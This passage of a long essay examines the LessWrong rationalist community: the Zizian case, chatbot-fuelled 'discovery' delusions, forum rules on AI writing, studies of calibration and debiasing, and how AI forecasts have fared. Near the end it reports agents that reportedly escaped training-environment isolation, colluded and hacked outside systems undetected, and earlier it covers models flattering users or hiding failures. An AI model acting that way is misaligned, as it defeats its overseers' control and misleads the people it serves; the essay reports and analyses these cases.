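- In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering a Border Patrol agent and could face the death penalty. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, describes a September hearing at which the lawyers were still arguing about sharing evidence.
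- In California, two people are due to go on trial in January 2027 over a 2022 attack on a landlord, Curtis Lind. Prosecutors have charged another man, Maximilian Snyder, with killing Lind in January 2025, before Lind could testify.
- LaSota is not charged with any of the killings, according to Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal gun charge and will represent herself, as Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported in November.

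Brennan thinks the violence followed from a belief about decision theory, the study of how to choose well. Yudkowsky had proposed a version in which a person chooses as if the choice also determines what anyone able to predict them will expect. For example, if blackmailers can predict that someone will never pay, they have no reason to threaten that person. According to Brennan, the Zizians concluded that a person should always escalate when threatened, and they had argued for this seriously and coherently for years before anyone was hurt.

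The blackmail example falls far short of supporting the conclusion. Suppose fighting a threat is 100 times as bad for a person as giving in. They should expect to do better by always fighting only if they think it will prevent more than 99% of the threats they would otherwise receive. The policy can deter only people who know about it and respond to it, and most landlords and police officers don't know which decision theory a stranger follows. Anyone who saw even a modest chance that they had misunderstood the theory would have had a strong reason not to stake lives on it.

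Brennan admits that this account of the Zizians is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview. The account also depends on facts that no court has established. The group's writings about decision theory are on record, but whether they led anyone to kill is a question of motive.

### Ideas or isolation

Many academics who study abusive groups think that members do what the group wants because of threats, lack of sleep, a manipulative leader or the loss of outside friends, and that the doctrine is a rationalisation. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main cause in their groups.

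They argue, in part, that LessWrong encourages habits that are risky in combination. Members admire "taking ideas seriously", which means working out what a belief implies and acting on it, and "agency", which means pursuing goals even by unusual or forbidden means. Most people avoid the harm a bad argument could do because they never act on it. Members also learn that experts are often wrong. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both groups, told Brennan that some members then hand their thinking over to someone else, "but not to the typical authorities".

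If AI is about to cause human extinction, almost any sacrifice looks small compared with a chance of preventing it, and people who can't contribute through ordinary work may attach themselves to anyone who offers them a role. One interviewee said that this kind of story makes small things seem very big, and big things seem about the same size as small ones, so that a traffic stop feels like an argument about the dishes. A sense of purpose keeps some members from questioning their alarm, and it may also keep them in a bad group.

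Snyder's case is Brennan's best evidence that beliefs can do this without social pressure. He seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so nobody in the group had much opportunity to coerce him. But the case depends on an unproven charge, and having little contact with LaSota doesn't show that he had friends who would argue with him.

The case for blaming isolation is that many people held similar ideas without coming to harm. Early rationalists at a shared home called Benton House also believed they were helping to save the future. One of them, Mike Blume, arrived depressed and unemployed. He told Brennan that his mood and productivity improved a great deal there, and he now works as a programmer. Within Leverage, researchers who worked on practical projects, such as starting a cryptocurrency, had a much better time than those who analysed each other's minds for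 ten hours at a stretch. People doing practical work can tell when they have failed, for example because a program doesn't run, but a conversation about hidden motives has no such test.

Isolation also makes a cascade easy to arrange. The leader of Black Lotus, a rationalist camp at the Burning Man festival, would ask several followers to talk to anyone who objected to his behaviour. If, say, three out of four told him he was in the wrong, he sent the fourth. The objector heard only that follower's opinion and could not know that the leader had selected it.

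The two explanations, ideas and isolation, are more compatible than either side suggests. A group's ideas largely determine what kind of mistake it makes, since a group without a decision theory won't make mistakes in applying one. Contact with outsiders affects whether anyone catches the mistake. But ideas can also cause isolation, because a group that considers outsiders unenlightened will stop listening to them.

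The wider community sometimes added to the isolation. Leverage's staff went to fewer rationalist parties because they had to defend their employer there. The Center for Applied Rationality stopped inviting LaSota to its events after staff raised concerns, and she and three others were arrested at a protest outside one in 2019. In Yudkowsky's account of evaporative cooling, the doubters leave and the core becomes more extreme. Here, some of the most extreme people left and lost contact with almost everyone who might have argued with them, while the main community probably became more moderate. Following Yudkowsky's advice to be slow to expel people would have kept them in contact, but at some risk to everyone else at the events.

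A third possibility is that these people were vulnerable before the norms or the isolation affected them. Brennan says that the Sequences attract people with serious problems who hope that someone will teach them to think perfectly and give them a role in saving humanity. Many members of the bad groups were poor, ill or cut off from their families, and had nowhere else to go.

One interviewee suspected that rationalists aren't more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about. Brennan's method can't settle this because it starts from groups that went wrong and has no comparable count for other groups, such as churches or start-ups. The Ruffian, a newsletter by an outside commentator, notes that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians but agrees with Brennan that the case isn't wholly anomalous. Seven defendants and a few dozen researchers are a tiny share of a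 community of thousands, so little can be inferred from them about how a typical member reasons, but they are good evidence that people can know the norms and still make extreme errors.

The norms for public discussion had little chance to work in these cases, because people can't vote on conversations in a private house or ask for the crux of a research paper that its author won't show them. Brennan therefore recommends keeping friends outside the community, and keeping work, housing and therapy separate. The article also advises people to distrust long chains of abstract reasoning, especially those that conclude they may hurt someone, and to consider adopting "ethical injunctions", things they won't do however good the argument seems.

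### Discoveries made with a chatbot

A person can now isolate themselves with a chatbot that agrees with them at any hour. By mid-2025 LessWrong's moderators were rejecting posts by newcomers who believed they had made a great discovery with a chatbot's help. A member wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* for these newcomers that July, at a moderator's request.

The post lists the usual signs. The chatbot has chosen a name, often Nova. It tells the user that they are among the first to understand it and that their conversations have awakened it. Together they have found a new framework for making AI safe, often involving "recursion", and the chatbot may have suggested publishing it on LessWrong. As an extreme case, the post quotes a Reddit user with no history of mental illness who ended up in a mental health facility a few weeks after first talking to a chatbot.

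A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it very good at inferring what sort of person wrote something and where the conversation is going. Developers then train it to give answers that people rate highly. The resulting system can detect what a particular user would like to hear and provide it. The Reddit user had been asking leading questions as a game and getting leading answers back. The post's author doubts that the model intends to deceive anyone.

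A person can make the three friends' mistake alone by talking to a chatbot. Suppose an idea has a 1% chance of being an important discovery, and the chatbot would praise 99% of good ideas and 90% of bad ones. Its praise has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and should barely change the user's credence. If the user instead doubles the odds after each of ten enthusiastic conversations, as if each were an independent expert's approval, they will reach 91%. The post argues that telling the chatbot to be brutally honest doesn't help, because a critic who attacks everything is no more informative than one who praises everything.

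In the comments, a researcher at the company AE Studio complained that the post came close to assuming that AI systems have no experiences, when nobody knows whether they do. The author replied that they might have experiences, but that a special conversation with a stranger was very unlikely to have awakened an AI.

The post's warning that models stop being reliable where original work begins is out of date. Models have since produced original results, so a moderator can no longer dismiss a discovery just because an AI helped make it. This makes an outside check more important. A computer can verify a proof independently of the chatbot, but a new framework for AI safety usually has no such test. The post's advice to put such ideas in a few sentences of one's own and show them to other people still seems sound.

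LessWrong's rules on AI-written text have become stricter. The 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* let authors put such text in collapsible sections. *New LessWrong Editor!*, from March 2026, requires them to put it in a block labelled as AI-written. Software automatically rejects a post if the text outside these blocks looks too much like a model's writing, and it now treats established members much like new ones. Authors may use a model for light editing, but they must label the result if it rewrites several sentences in a row.

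The moderators' main objection to AI writing is that a post should be testimony. When an author writes that a result surprised them, readers take this as a report of what happened in the author's mind, and that report is worthless if a model made it up. One moderator cares more that the author vouches for each sentence as worth reading, and thinks that over three-quarters of members would be wrong to give AI a significant part in their writing.

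Members objected that the rule puts careful work in the same category as rubbish. One proposed that authors state that they stand by a post as firmly as if they had written all of it. A moderator answered that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true. One of the objectors soon supplied an example. He had dictated two-thirds of a long series, had a model tidy the transcripts, and reported that he noticed no loss of quality. When he reread the text later, he found it "basically useless" and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand. He mostly blamed his dictation, which had been too brief for anyone else to follow.

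The rule has a large gap because it covers wording more than ideas. Authors may use facts and arguments they got from a model without labeling them, as long as they write the sentences themselves. Someone who has come to believe a false theory about AI through conversations with a chatbot can therefore comply by writing it up in their own words. One member said that knowing where the facts came from mattered far more than who chose the words, and suggested that authors flag anything they had taken from a model and not checked.

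## Whether learning these practices makes people less biased

Members of LessWrong have tested their own reasoning several times, mostly in surveys open to any visitor to the forum. Long-standing members usually do better than newcomers. The surveys can't show whether the forum taught these members to reason better or attracted and kept people who already did.

### The forum's tests of itself

The 2012 survey, which Scott Alexander ran, drew 1,195 responses. It asked people to guess when Thomas Bayes, who gave Bayes' rule its name, was born, and how confident they were of being within 20 years of the right answer, 1701. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) breaks the answers down by confidence:

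| Stated confidence | People | Share who were right |
|---|---|---|
| 15–25% | 242 | 10% |
| 45–55% | 118 | 17% |
| 65–75% | 34 | 26% |
| 85–95% | 20 | 60% |
| 95–100% | 23 | 86% |

On average, people gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, and about 16% of them were. Alexander called the results "atrocious". He hoped that casual visitors were to blame, but the results were just as bad among the about 210 people who had been in the community for at least two years and had earned at least 100 points from other members' votes.

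A single question is a poor test of calibration, because everyone can make the same mistake on it. Many people feel sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so a thousand wrong answers to that question would mainly show that the question is misleading. In the discussion under *2012 survey results*, one respondent thought their own wrong assumption could explain half of the error. Alexander also suspected that the question was at fault, since Bayesian statistics seems modern and people may expect Bayes to have lived later than he did. The previous year's results had been encouraging.

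The 2014 survey asked ten calibration questions. The 1,141 people who answered all of them properly expected to get 4.8 right on average and got 4.4. The gap was small because people were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the two errors partly cancelled out. When asked to name the densest planet, people were 35% confident on average, and 18% were right. On a question about a Norse god, they were 75% confident, and 87% were right.

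Active members did somewhat better. Those with at least 1,000 points overestimated their score by 0.14 questions, compared with 0.39 for everyone, and the 91 people who had attended a full workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality overestimated theirs by 0.15. But people with high intelligence or college admission scores also overestimated theirs by only 0.15. The differences are small enough for marking decisions to matter, since accepting misspelled answers cut the average overestimate for everyone from 0.54 to 0.39. A combined measure of people's ties to the community explained less than 1% of the variation in overconfidence.

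The most favourable results come from five questions that the Center adapted from published research on bias and added to the 2012 survey. In one, Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say that there is not enough information.

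Another question was which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, has more days when over 60% of the babies are girls. The answer is the smaller one, because small samples vary more. The third question was a choice between $55 now and $75 in 60 days. The fourth was a choice among three migraine drugs, one of them a decoy that was clearly worse than a second drug and so might make the second look better than it was.

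| Answer | Earlier study | Least involved third of members | Most involved third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack and Anne: correct | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| Hospitals: correct | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| Waited for the $75 | About 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Chose the drug that the decoy did not favour | Unknown | 44% | 57% |

The fifth question tested anchoring, the tendency of people's guesses to move toward a number they have just seen. People typed in a random number up to 999 and then guessed the height in feet of the tallest redwood. Among Americans, guesses rose by about 14 feet for every 100 added to the random number. In the original study they rose by 55 feet, but that study had made it less obvious that the number was arbitrary. The most involved members were no better at resisting the anchor than the least involved.

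Intelligence does not explain most of these differences. Adjusting for test scores reduced the gap between the most and least involved members on the Jack and Anne question only from 27 percentage points to 24. But the people in the earlier studies were mostly students answering under different conditions, and some LessWrong members had probably seen the puzzles before. People who enjoy such puzzles are also more likely to stay on the forum. The decoy question is further weakened as evidence because it has no correct answer and the survey included no group that chose without the decoy.

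None of the five questions tested whether people judge evidence less critically when it supports what they want to believe, the error most likely to distort a forecast of catastrophe.

A later survey, in 2024, gave 279 respondents a harder test. Scattered through it were four questions about how much of one thing people would trade for another, such as dollars for IQ points. The trades formed a loop, so the answers could be checked for consistency. Someone who values a laptop at four bicycles and a bicycle at $200, for example, should value a laptop at $800. The respondents did poorly. Some blamed haste, and others pointed out that the first extra IQ point may be worth more than the hundredth. The survey had no outside group for comparison.

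### What changed after the workshops

Random assignment could separate the effect of training from the traits of people who seek it. The Center tried this in 2012, when it randomly admitted 15 applicants to early workshops and kept 17 others as a control group. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen, though the Center had expected a trial this small to detect only very large effects. The part of the study closest to testing whether people became more honest thinkers was a score of how well they reasoned in interviews about intellectual topics. The Center held these interviews before the workshops but dropped the measure because the scores proved unreliable.

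In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys reports a larger follow-up for the Center, this time without a control group. Of 196 people who filled in a survey shortly before a four-day workshop, 135 filled in another about a year later. They reported being happier and more conscientious, and said they now found a useful new technique every 59 days, up from every 98. The largest gain was in how effectively they said they approached their projects. It was 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. They did not report earning more or working longer hours.

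Keys also tested four kinds of reasoning error. Each question went to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody saw the same one twice. For three of the four errors, the study was too small to detect any bias even before the workshop. On the Jack and Anne question, 34% of those asked before the workshop and 43% of those asked afterwards were right. With about 60 people in each group, this result is compatible with anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26, so it does not show whether the workshops reduced this error.

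The gains people reported are harder to interpret. Keys puts less trust in some of the largest, because people had learned at the workshop which answers were desirable. For example, they were taught to plan for obstacles and then had to report in the survey whether they did. Dropouts seem to have been a smaller problem. When the Center followed up with people from the two latest workshops until 88% had replied, their average gain matched that of the whole sample. Keys also found no sign that people who waited longer before the second survey had improved more, as they would have if they were steadily improving anyway. A control group would still have provided much better evidence, since people may sign up for a workshop when they are ready to change their lives.

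Even a clear result might not apply to the Center's current teaching. CFAR's *november 2025 workshop pilot program* announced a new style of workshop; its main workshops had stopped in 2022. Anna Salamon, who helped found the Center, says many past participants were glad they came, but she suspects that some suffered subtle damage to their skills and outlook that neither they nor the staff could easily track. Surveys that ask people how they are doing could miss such harm.

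### Alexander's early doubt

In LessWrong's first year, Alexander had warned members not to expect too much. In "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great" (2009), he considered techniques beyond what an intelligent, scientifically literate person already knows. He thought they had given him greater clarity of mind but almost no practical benefits, such as money, status or discoveries. When another member asked people to list what they had gained, only a handful replied. Alexander guessed that the correlation between such training and success in life was closer to 0.1 than to 1, and a correlation of 0.1 would explain only 1% of the variation in success.

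One of his reasons was that people often know what they should do but lack the willpower to do it. He also thought that much skill is unconscious, so studying the mathematics of moving balls won't make someone good at pool. For a few days he noted every deliberate decision he made, and found that he hardly ever used the special techniques. When he did use them, he often failed to act on the answer.

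Salamon replied that intelligent people still make predictable mistakes, such as trying to persuade others by describing what they themselves would gain. A critic answered that a reminder about that one mistake would work as well as reading the whole site and take far less time. A defender thought it better to learn the pattern behind many such mistakes. Other members argued that good reasoning mainly prevents disasters, such as joining a cult. That claim looks weaker after what happened at Leverage Research.

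A better reply was that a shortage of rationalist billionaires is weak evidence about whether the training helps an ordinary member. If people could get rich only by winning a lottery, every rich person would have made a bad bet, and people who refused to play would be better off on average.

Alexander deliberately excluded truth from his definition of a practical benefit, so the techniques could fail his test and still improve someone's beliefs about AI. He observed that people reason carefully about their own business but go on "wild flights of fancy" about politics, religion and philosophy. Training could therefore help most on subjects where mistakes do the thinker little harm, but people seldom find out when they are wrong about those subjects.

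### Training that has worked

Outside the community, psychologists have shown that training can reduce some biases. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of quantities such as yearly American egg production. Only about 2% of the ranges should have missed the true value, but in one set of 1,000, 42.6% did. Other students received feedback on their first answers and then tried new questions. Their miss rate fell from 34% to 19%, which was still more than nine times the 2% target.

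The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, tested whether training in probabilistic reasoning improves forecasts. Its volunteers forecast elections, conflicts and other world events in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned some of them to less than an hour of training, which taught them to start from how often similar events happen, average different estimates and watch for common biases. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were about 6 to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters.

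An improvement of 10% would take a score of 0.20 to 0.18. That is like giving the actual outcome of every question a probability of 58%, when an untrained person would give it 55%. The gain is modest, but large for an hour's work. Because the project assigned people at random, this is much stronger evidence that training helps than anything in the LessWrong surveys.

Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested computer games meant to reduce bias. Players looked for a missing person, made judgements along the way, and got feedback on the biases they had shown. Other participants watched a video about the same biases. Bias on the researchers' tests was at least 32% lower right after the games, and at least 24% lower two months or more later. The videos reduced it by about 19% or more at both times.

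These tests covered biases that the training had just explained, so people might have learned mainly to recognise that kind of question. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) checked this with business students, who played one of the games either before or after working on an apparently unrelated case. The students had to decide whether a team should enter a car race despite signs of engine trouble, using data that resembled those available before the *Challenger* launch. Students who had already played were 29% less likely to choose the tempting but worse option. This is good evidence that training can carry over to a new problem, although this one had a right answer that students could find in the data.

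### Why intelligence and knowledge are not enough

People who do well on tests of reasoning can still favour their own side. Keith Stanovich and Richard West told American students about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. When the car was German, 78% wanted to ban it from American roads, but when it was an American Ford, only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher college admission scores showed about as much of this bias as those with lower scores. Doing well on the Jack and Anne question is therefore weak evidence that a member of LessWrong will be fair to opposing arguments about AI.

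Learning about biases doesn't always help people see their own. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) found that people thought themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, a tendency called the bias blind spot. After reading that people tend to rate themselves too favourably, most still insisted that their own ratings were accurate. West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that the blind spot was no smaller in people who did better on cognitive tests, and if anything slightly larger. Morewedge's first game did reduce the blind spot on his tests, so practice may reduce it more than reading does.

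A more worrying claim is that skill makes partisan bias worse. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 Americans a table of results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to work if you look only at the largest number, but 84% of the patients without it improved, compared with 75% of those with it. Other participants saw the same kind of table labelled as the effect of a handgun ban on crime.

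People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate participants were also the most divided. Kahan's team called this motivated numeracy and suggested that people use their skill selectively, checking the figures more carefully when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

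The effect has not held up. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find reliable support for it in a preregistered replication. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample, which suggests that numerical ability neither causes partisan bias nor reduces it. Critics of LessWrong therefore can't rely on this research to argue that statistical training helps members fool themselves. Taber and Lodge's most politically knowledgeable students were the most biased, but they also held the strongest opinions, and political knowledge is different from numerical ability.

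### From questions with answers to questions without

Nearly all the successful training used questions whose answers people could learn within minutes or months. Some of what it taught should still help with forecasts of extinction. People can ask whether they would have accepted a study with the opposite result, or check that their probabilities add up, without knowing how the future will turn out.

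Learning how much to trust one's own confidence is different, because it depends on seeing the answers. Suppose Ana and Ben, the invented researchers, both learn from trivia questions that when they feel 95% sure, they are right 80% of the time. If Ana is 95% sure that AI will cause a disaster, the correction lowers her estimate to 80%. If Ben is 95% sure that it won't, the correction raises his estimate of the chance of disaster from 5% to 20%, which still leaves them 60 percentage points apart. Both have probably improved, since they can't both have been right to feel so sure, but the exercise gives no reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

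The correction could also be the wrong size. People in the 2014 survey needed to lower their confidence on the question about planets and raise it on the question about the Norse god. To choose the right correction for AI, Ana and Ben would have to know how misleading the question is, and nobody has seen the answers to a set of similar questions. Trivia also lacks the pressures that make AI a difficult subject, such as the risk of losing a job or friends by changing your mind.

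Researchers could test for bias about AI without waiting to see whether a disaster happens. They could ask newcomers how likely they think a catastrophe is, then randomly assign them to training or a waiting list. Later, everyone would read the same safety study, except that half the participants would read that the model deceived its testers and half that it did not. Worried people would probably rate the study as better research if it reported deception, and unworried people if it did not. If training reduces bias, this difference should be smaller among the trained participants. Some of the difference could come from people's starting beliefs rather than bias, but random assignment would give both groups a similar mix of beliefs. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on LessWrong's members.

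## How the community's forecasts have turned out

People can also judge LessWrong's members by their published forecasts of how fast AI will improve, how it will behave, and whether it will cause a catastrophe. By December 2026, anyone can check many of the forecasts about speed and a few about behaviour, but not yet a forecast that AI will cause extinction by 2100.

Even the forecasts that can be checked are easy to misread. A forum with thousands of members produces many conflicting predictions, and its admirers and critics later remember the ones that support their view of the forum.

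### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who studies AI risk, collected some of the failures in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had recently written that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were taking Yudkowsky's word for it.

Two of the predictions have clearly failed. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive no later than 2010. He expected it to cause human extinction unless superintelligence came first. In 2001, he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The nanotechnology prediction is more relevant today because it was a confident forecast of catastrophe from a new technology.

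In a third example, a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who discover some deep insights and write an AI that can improve its own code. In his scenario, economic output might then grow by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and developers have since needed enormous amounts of both. A sudden jump could still happen, but a small group of programmers is much less likely to start it.

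Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked. In comments under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he later explained that he had read many old documents, come to think that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and then used the first examples that came to mind. A few bad predictions would mean little if Yudkowsky had made hundreds, and nobody has compiled a full list. But Yudkowsky based major decisions on these predictions. He founded his institute in large part because he feared nanotechnology, and he spent years trying to build the AI he had predicted. A person has only a few beliefs that important, so it is harder to explain these failures as the result of selective examples.

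Garfinkel also wrote that Yudkowsky had never seemed to take such mistakes into account in public. That is too strong, since in 2008 Yudkowsky dismissed as gibberish one of his earlier forecasts of when AI would arrive.

Another AI researcher replied that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that most people with clean records have never made a big claim. This critic also pointed out that effective altruists had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Their agreement is weak evidence, because many of them learned the subject from him. The point about new ground is better, but Garfinkel answered that an original thinker may still be bad at choosing probabilities. The critic accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. Yudkowsky's arguments are therefore worth reading, but there is little reason to adopt his probabilities.

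### Cotra's Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s. Her report, known as Bio Anchors, gave "transformative" AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100, according to a 2022 summary on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, using biological comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated how fast the supply of "effective" computation was growing, taking into account spending on chips, the falling price of computation, and better algorithms, which get more out of each calculation. She used these two estimates to calculate when there would be enough computation to train such an AI.

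Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found that its strangest assumptions had held up. AI had improved mainly through more computation, and Cotra had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. Her big mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, her model implied that effective computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When an analyst put the measured rates into a later version of her model, its date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, moved from 2043 to 2030.

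Cotra warned readers that she had spent the least time on algorithms. She relied mainly on one paper about an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out this weakness at the time, but she did not account for it in her probabilities. She gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as forecasters now typically expect.

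Yudkowsky had also criticised the report, and gave Bryan Caplan roughly even odds on 2030. He thought that some new kind of AI would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. He was right that her dates were too late, but Alexander found that no such change had happened, so Yudkowsky scores better than Cotra on dates but worse on reasons.

Alexander had no actual arrival date to compare with Cotra's, so he compared her forecast with newer ones, including the "vibes" of 2026. He had helped write one of the best known of these newer forecasts. Her median of 2052 has therefore become much less credible, but it has not yet been proved wrong. The parts he praised may also owe something to luck. Cotra estimated how far algorithms lagged behind the brain from comparisons such as the efficiency of dialysis machines and kidneys. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a reader's observation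 that these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

Cotra has since made forecasts that are easier to score. In January 2026 she listed ten things AI might do that year, giving five about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. She assessed them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had clearly done two of them, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably done two more, including producing research good enough for a top mathematics journal. It was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

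Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply five successes over the year, or about three by mid-August at an even pace, and AI had achieved between two and four, so the count alone doesn't show a faster pace. Most of the surprise came from mathematics, where AI was well ahead of her forecast.

### Kokotajlo's first scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* on LessWrong, describing what he expected to happen in AI each year until 2026. He complained that writers of most stories start with the ending and arrange events to reach it. He instead started with 2022 and asked what would most plausibly come next.

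*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by another user of the forum, graded 35 of his claims:

| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date might take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". He also listed some errors: the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024, AI mastered the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the expected wave of AI propaganda never came. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, the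 journalist Collier (2026) called the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

People are still discussing this essay partly because it turned out well. If 100 people had written such forecasts in 2021, each with a 2% chance of doing this well by luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. Detailed forecasts covering several years were rare, so luck is probably not the main explanation. But Kokotajlo did not give a probability for each claim, so it is hard to tell the bold claims from those that any well-informed person would have made.

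### AI 2027

Kokotajlo's next scenario is a fairer test, because it became famous before anyone knew how it would turn out. He published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Alexander, the successful competitive forecaster Eli Lifland, and others. In the scenario, AI takes over improving AI during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

Lifland told the interviewer Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the *AI 2027* team chose what it thought most likely on the big questions, then added details it knew were individually unlikely. For example, the team gave only a 10 or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AIs develop. It would therefore be a mistake to grade the story as a single prediction.

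The AI Futures Project mostly measures how fast events are moving compared with its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. One of the biggest misses was on a test in which AI fixes real software bugs. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted.

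The overall figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Counting each one equally gives an average of 75%. The team preferred to average by category, because 7 of its 15 predictions were about computing power. That is sensible, but the team chose this method after seeing the results.

Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70 to 90% in August. The August update dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, so part of the apparent improvement may come from grading a different set of predictions. The team also admitted that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. It said its largest error was about public attention to AI, because the survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase.

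Newspapers often reported that the authors had confidently predicted AGI in 2027. In fact, 2027 was the single most likely year in their view, but they thought AGI would probably come later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which each man thought AGI was 50% likely:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
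|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Both men then moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected.

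In November they made another large change, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. The team calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. All the authors now expect that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027.

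The team has moved its date both earlier and later, which counts against comparing it to a failed prophet who only postpones the end. The revisions also show how uncertain the dates are. In February the team thought events were moving too slowly for its scenario, but in November it thought they were moving too fast for its model. The latest change relies heavily on one estimate with a wide range, since METR would not have been surprised if progress had sped up by only 1.3 times. If AI was responsible for the same share of that smaller increase, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.2.

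The new forecast will also be hard to score if governments or companies deliberately slow development. The team decided in August that its dates would assume developers go as fast as they technically can, so the forecast will not have failed if they slow down on purpose and the predicted events don't happen in 2027.

### How AI has behaved

*AI 2027* also predicted that in 2025 AI agents would look impressive in demonstrations but make ridiculous mistakes in practice, and that models would flatter researchers and, in a few staged tests, hide evidence that they had failed at a task. The team judged most of these predictions accurate, though it admitted that one long passage about training was already true when published.

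Another prediction in the scenario was that ordinary use would produce no unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The AI Futures Project lists a possible counterexample from 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had encouraged it to some extent, so it is unclear whether the prediction failed.

The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026. According to Singal, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from each other in a training environment, but they found ways to communicate and work together. They hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as well as some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it.

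This supports people who warned that developers would lose track of what their systems were doing. It is hard to say how much credit they deserve, because their warnings had no date or probability. The behaviour that matters most to the forecast of catastrophe is also still untested, because in the scenario's fatal ending the AI behaves well until it no longer needs people.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

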